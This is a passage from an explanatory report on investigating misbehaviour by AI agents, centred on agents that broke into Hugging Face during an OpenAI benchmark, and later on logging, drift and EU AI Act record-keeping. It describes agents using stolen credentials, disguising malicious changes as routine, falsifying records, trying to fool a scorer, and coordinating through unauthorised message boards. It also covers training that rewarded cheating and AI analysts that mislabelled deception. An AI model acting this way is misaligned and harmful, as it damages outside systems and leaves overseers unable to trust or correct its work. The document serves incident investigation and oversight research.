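Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The model searched every transcript 12 times, each time for one type of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones and wrote a summary. The investigators themselves read selected extracts.

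The AI analysts, who wrote well over a thousand pages, were often unreliable, according to Wijk and colleagues. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled the change as routine, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators believe a human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

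Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have caught it if one had lied.

These weaknesses affect claims that something never happened more than claims that it did. An AI analyst that reports finding something can quote the log entry for a person to check. For example, the search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten candidates, of which between three and six were real, and none of those agents actually alerted one. Claims that something never happened are harder to check because they depend on the analyst having missed nothing. They deserve less confidence because automated methods often miss the decisive step in long logs.

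Anthropic had a similar problem on a larger scale when it searched for cases of its models breaking into real systems during cybersecurity tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a separate batch that contained a fourth incident. That incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

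Anthropic first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is mildly reassuring, since a method that misses half of all such incidents would find all four only one time in 16. However, the known incidents may have been easier to find than others. Both companies' early gaps came from the choice of transcripts, so better AI analysts would not have fixed them.

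### Collaboration and stated reasons

The transcripts were most informative when an agent changed its behaviour because of something it had read. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one because the main list of messages had become too long. The investigators believe it had not seen the first. Later, an agent looked inside another agent's mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, and made its own. By July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

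An action-reward log would show only that agents had started to create folders. The transcripts also show what each agent had read beforehand, so an investigator can often tell copying from independent invention. The same method showed that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments directly or indirectly from the coordinator with PHASEONE in its name.

The agents' reasons for attacking Hugging Face are less certain. An AI analyst labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. It judged information about the scorer to be the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely,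 and they often found these two motives hard to separate.

OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents looked for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions better would help prevent similar incidents if the agents wanted solutions, but clearly stating how scoring works might help more if they wanted to fool the scorer.

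For such questions, *Model Incrimination* (2026) recommends reading the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about its motives, then testing them by changing the environment. Here, researchers could put new agents in a sealed copy of the environment, tell them truthfully that nobody would check how they obtained the answer, and see whether they still tried to break in. The investigators could not run any experiment on the model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

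The agents often knew that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such reasoning doesn't prove that the agents had bad intent, or that the impossible task was to blame. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. The agents' stated awareness of the rules makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a solvable task.

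OpenAI's figures suggest that the tasks themselves drove much of the behaviour. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This comparison is close to an experiment, because the benchmark presumably assigns tasks without regard to an agent's character. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, perhaps because agents that worked longer had more time to find the board.

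### What training contributed

None of this explains why the model responded to an impossible task by breaking into another company. The independent investigation did not cover the model's training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI examined the training, using AI to review the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs.

It found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, which the interface did not allow. The agent gained full control of the machine and used it to change the time, and training rewarded this too.

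OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model. In one of those runs, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to access. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI had not meant agents to share, rose sharply. Agents had used the software store as a message board during training since May, and the model that drove the attack had trained during that period.

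The rewards for cheating plausibly taught the model to cheat, but the rate may also have risen because the model became more capable and so found more opportunities. OpenAI deliberately trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may also have raised the rate. OpenAI believes that the improvised messaging grew out of the model's training with an official collaboration tool. Any of these causes could produce the same curves, and OpenAI has not reported how much each contributed.

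In OpenAI's preliminary tests of safeguards, giving agents the instructions and software from its coding product cut their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the previous level. OpenAI does not name the model it tested. The result is evidence that the set-up strongly affects behaviour, but it does not show what training had taught the model that attacked Hugging Face.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

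On July 28, 2026, the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and to investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them.

According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. Investigators would then look for the root cause, examining whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the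 cause.

Answering these questions takes much more access than the August investigation had.

| Access in METR's proposal | Access in the August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
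| AI classifiers run over the training data | None |
| Ablation tests | None |

The classifiers would count how often similar incidents occurred during training, much as OpenAI did in its own review. In an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changes, so the test is an intervention rather than a replay. For the model in the attack, they could leave out the tasks in which cheating had earned a reward, or the training with the collaboration tool, and compare the resulting models.

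Ablation would be expensive for a model of this size. Researchers might get a rough answer from a smaller model, though it may not have found the same ways to cheat. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

### Who controls the access

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The company could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they note. One of these is information about how the main model was trained and used, which a root-cause investigation would need.

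A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blames OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants "NTSB-level access" (the NTSB is the US agency that investigates plane crashes) and suggests that the law should require it after serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

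Greater access produced better findings. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they described gaps in the data, and they learned of the falsified records only on the last visit. If they had published after the first two days, as originally planned, their report would have omitted those records.

The two sides also disagree about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI describes it as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI's own timeline is evidence against calling it an outlier, because agents had already built message boards in May and taken over the software store in June. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and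 the improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to The Decoder, in May 2026 METR had also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for. The alert in June shows that someone also has to recognise the importance of what a monitor finds.

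### Adaptation without retraining

The agents changed their behaviour a great deal in five days. They adopted mailboxes, took assignments and, after one accidentally impersonated another, began to sign messages cryptographically. These were evaluation runs, and nobody has shown that any model's weights changed during the incident. The text the agents read and the files and tools they shared did change, so the investigators could explain many changes in behaviour by finding the message an agent had read just before. If training had updated the model between one day and the next, they would also have needed a level 3 record.

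The changes nevertheless outlasted individual agents. Before its run ended, the agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with the same task. After July 13, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. Comparing the agents' weights and original instructions would not have revealed these influences, because they passed through the shared store.

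## Surveys and laws: keeping records useful over months and years

The investigators of the OpenAI incident reconstructed events that were a few weeks old. A company that runs agents for years may have to explain a change that began long before anyone noticed it. By then the log is harder to use, even if it is complete and unedited.

### A thousand nights later

Suppose the validator makes one small change to its rules every night for 1,000 nights, or about two years and nine months. The age rule stays in force throughout. Assume at first that none of the other changes affects the score, which stays at 0.90, and that the cleaner chooses the median on about 900 nights and estimation on about 100.

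The cleaner still favours the median. Its average for the median is 0.90 − 0.08/900, or 0.8999, because Monday's 0.82 was 0.08 below every later score. Its average for estimation is 0.90 − 0.05/100, or 0.8995, because of Tuesday's 0.85. Without those two scores, both averages would be exactly 0.90 and the cleaner would favour neither. To explain tonight's choice, an investigator therefore needs two log lines from almost three years ago.

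Suppose each of the validator's changes adds one wrong prediction in every 10,000. If the company tests the model on a different sample of 800 customers each night, chance alone moves the score by about 0.01, a hundred times the effect of one change. A gate that checks for drops of 0.05, like the one Tayebati and colleagues tested, would be very unlikely to catch any single change. After 1,000 changes, though, the score would have fallen from 0.90 to about 0.80.

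If one bad change had caused the whole fall, an engineer could find it by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the fall, and so on. For 1,000 versions this takes about ten tests. This method doesn't help when every change contributes equally, and it requires old versions that still run. If the validator depends on a language model that the developer has since retired, the engineer can read the old rules but can't test how the validator would have behaved.

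Old log entries lose their meaning too. The first Monday's "Keep current rules" refers to a list that the company may no longer have. A company that stores only the changes must apply 600 of them to rebuild version 600, and one missing change makes every later version unreliable. Saving a full copy after every 100 changes limits the damage to 99 versions.

By this point the two agents' log is only about 2,000 lines long, and one person could read it in a day. Checking how the changes interact is harder, because a thousand changes form 499,500 pairs and any pair could conflict, as dropping the age rule did with deleting the estimation code. In larger systems the log is also too long for people to read, as Anthropic found when it had 481 million transcripts to search.

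### Evidence of drift

Most evidence that agents drift comes from experiments in test environments, including those with the customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds, the models whose safety declined as they trained on their own tasks, and the agents that accumulated 70 rules. OpenAI reviewed training runs of its own models in which cheating became more common, but the review didn't cover months of use by customers.

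*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose behaviour depends on information kept from earlier sessions. An agent that runs once a day counts as always-on if it uses such information, but one that runs continuously and forgets everything between requests does not. The survey describes a benchmark in which agents frequently acted on outdated memories. It also cites a finding that agents violated users' earlier corrections most of the time, even when they had recalled them. Another work it covers describes how routine interactions can gradually weaken the checks where an agent asks for confirmation, so that it does more without permission.

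One study in the survey audited 2,050 real memory entries and found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation. This suggests that an agent's stored information can grow without anyone deciding that it should, but the audit did not measure whether behaviour changed as a result. Ding and colleagues found no long-term case study of recovery from bad information in a production system. These sources therefore don't show how fast a deployed group of self-modifying agents would drift.

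### Static logs and lineage

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the operations and properties they cover. A work can count in more than one row.

| Topic | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing information to the store | 200 |
| Provenance | 153 |
| Auditing how the agent used information | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rollback | 27 |

About a third of the works address provenance, but only 6% offer any way to undo decisions that relied on bad information. None reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. The counts don't cover all relevant work, and the works from 2026 are mostly preprints. The real shares may be even lower, because the search specifically targeted work on rollback, deletion and permissions. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first labels, and the two sets agreed fairly well (0.82 for operations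 and 0.74 for properties).

The survey finds that most provenance work consists of static logging, which records an event but doesn't update the record afterward. Deletion and rollback require lineage, which here connects every stored item to its sources and to everything later derived from it, rather than connecting versions as in a coding agent's family tree.

Suppose an engineer discovers that Wednesday's 0.90 was misleading. A static log contains the score and its date. With lineage, the engineer could also trace the score to the cleaner's average for the median, the choices that relied on that average, and the prediction models that the company trained on the resulting tables, then decide what to reset. The company would need similar links to delete a customer's personal data on request, because traces of the customer's row may remain in copies, summaries and trained models.

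Agents often break these links when they condense their records. The cleaner's average is a mild case, because if the company knows that it covers 900 scores, it can subtract one and recalculate. But when a language model condenses a year of notes into a page of prose, nobody can remove one note's contribution unless the system recorded which notes each passage used.

Current systems are poor at carrying an update or removal through to the entries that depend on it. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark of this ability by Jung and colleagues, in which scores on two tasks were 3% and 1%. Public documentation also suggests that commercial assistants rarely track lineage. Users can usually view and delete saved memories, but the documentation seldom describes a way to trace what the system derived from them. In ChatGPT, deleting a saved memory and deleting the conversation it came from are separate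 operations.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit assessment and some medical devices. The requirement probably wouldn't apply to a model that predicts cancelled subscriptions, but it would normally apply to one that ranks job applicants. Suppose the validator and the cleaner prepare applicants' records for a ranking model. Many applicants leave years of experience blank, and the validator's rule removes all of them.

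According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* interprets "lifetime" as the period from deployment to decommissioning, not just the current release. Article 12 lists required log fields only for certain biometric systems, which must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the results. For other systems, the log must serve three purposes, which the table applies to an action-reward log of the recruitment system.

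| Purpose in Article 12 | What the log would contribute |
|---|---|
| Identify situations that may create a risk or amount to a substantial modification | Shows that the validator added a rule, but not how many applicants it removed or whether the provider had planned for it |
| Help the provider monitor the system after release | Shows a rising score, but not that the score now leaves out some applicants |
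| Help the organisation using the system monitor its operation | Shows which steps ran and when, but not what they did to an applicant's record |

The log would meet the requirement to record events automatically, but it would probably fail the first purpose, and it would be misleading for the second. Adding the pipeline versions and the number of applicants each step removed would fix much of this. A court or regulator could still disagree, since no finished standard defines what is enough.

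Article 12 also doesn't require an explanation of why a policy changed. A provider could identify a risky rule and withdraw it without knowing how the cleaner's averages had changed. Reconstructing an agent's decisions requires a fuller record, including the tools it called, their inputs and outputs, the plans it rejected and the retrieved information that influenced it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is best placed to keep their separate records consistent.

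The log retention period required by the EU AI Act is much shorter than a system's lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

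After 1,000 nights, a company that kept only six months of logs would have records of about 183 changes and have deleted the other 817. The deleted records would include the two scores behind the cleaner's preference. One could argue that an "appropriate" period for a system that keeps learning lasts as long as old records still affect its behaviour, but Article 19 does not specify this.

### Systems that keep learning

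A log has to help identify any "substantial modification" of a system, because the modified system legally counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the AI Act's requirements). According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under general EU product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests of aspects that the change did not affect.

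An agent that learns every night could trigger repeated assessments, so the Act makes an exception. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes together with a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

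The cleaner suits this approach because it has only two methods. A provider could test both beforehand, and switching between them would be a planned change. The validator can write any rule, so the provider can't test every possible change. The provider could instead set limits, for example that no rule may remove more than 1% of applicants, and that accuracy for applicants with incomplete records may not fall by more than 0.01.

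These limits work only if the company measures change from the right starting point. If each change lowers accuracy by 0.0001, all 1,000 changes are far inside the limit of 0.01 when compared with the previous night's version, but the system reaches that limit after 100 changes, and exceeds it on the next, when compared with the version that the provider originally assessed. Schnurr writes that learning must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, which favours comparing with the assessed version. To do that, the company has to keep that version, or at least its test results, for as long as the system is in use.

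Schnurr also notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan avoids repeated assessments, but if it permits almost any rule, it gives little protection against a harmful one. Even without self-modifying agents, some ordinary changes are hard to classify, such as when a company retrains a recruitment system on newer data of the same kind, adjusts its scoring weights, or replaces its underlying language model. In June 2026, the European Commission was preparing guidelines on such cases. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable rules. However, he says explicitly that reading the exceptions too generously could weaken the Act.

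Several connected systems are harder to regulate than one. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The fourth allocates beds, partly from the third system's output. The first supplier then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system's supplier tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

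The same can happen to the validator and the cleaner, as their two conflicting edits showed. So a company would need a plan for the whole pipeline as well as one for each agent.

For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The recruitment pipeline could develop such a feedback loop. If the validator removes applicants with incomplete records, the ranking model never learns to assess them, and its poor predictions for them become a reason to keep removing them. An action-reward log would show a steady or rising score throughout. To detect the loop, an investigator would have to track the removed applicants separately and link each rule to the data that later models learned from.

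### Dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is August 2, 2028. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review. Articles written before then, including Help Net Security's, give the old date. Providers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although authorities must take a company's size into account.

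The delay came partly from missing technical standards. In April 2026, Help Net Security reported that two relevant standards were still unfinished drafts. prEN 18229-1 is a European standard on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC DIS 24970 is an international one on logging in AI systems. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after release, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties of recruitment system providers begin.

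Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly, at which point all the duties apply. It is unclear whether a rule that the validator writes for itself would count as a significant change. Either way, a company that relies on this exemption would be wise to keep a version history, because without one it would have trouble showing that the design had not changed.

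### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

Keeping a log of the recruitment pipeline for years would give an intruder more to steal, since it could contain applicants' names, work histories and rejected applications. Data-protection law takes precedence over the Act's retention rule, so the six-month minimum does not automatically override an applicant's right to have data deleted. A cautious company may even treat six months as the maximum.

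Tamper protection makes deletion harder. Ding and colleagues note that an append-only ledger blocks every revision, so deleting data on request would break that rule. One solution is to keep personal data in a separate store and put only a fingerprint of it in the protected log. The company can then delete the data without changing the log. The fingerprint needs a random secret mixed in, because otherwise anyone could work out a value such as an age by trying every possibility.

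A company can also keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The rule texts, the scores, the cleaner's averages and the code that updates them contain little or no personal data, and they explain most of the cleaner's behaviour. The company could keep these for years and delete applicants' rows much sooner, after saving a count of the people each rule removed. This is harder with language-model agents, whose prompts and memories mix instructions with personal details. Once the rows are deleted, an investigator who suspects that a rule harmed a particular group can check only if someone counted that group beforehand.

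Logs take little storage, but saved copies of a model can take a lot. At 512 bytes per entry, the size in Agent Flight Recorder's tests, an agent that logs one event per second produces about 16 gigabytes a year. One copy of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 1,000 copies take 140 terabytes. Agents that change only their prompts, rules or code need much less storage, since their owner can keep one copy of the model and a few kilobytes for each change. If an agent retrains its model every night, its owner may have to save only some of the versions.

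Companies may also object that prompts, rules and code would show competitors how a product works. Article 12 requires systems to record events but does not require companies to publish the log, so an auditor can inspect it in confidence. OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators allowed this kind of confidential access, but it kept details of the main model's training out of the public report.
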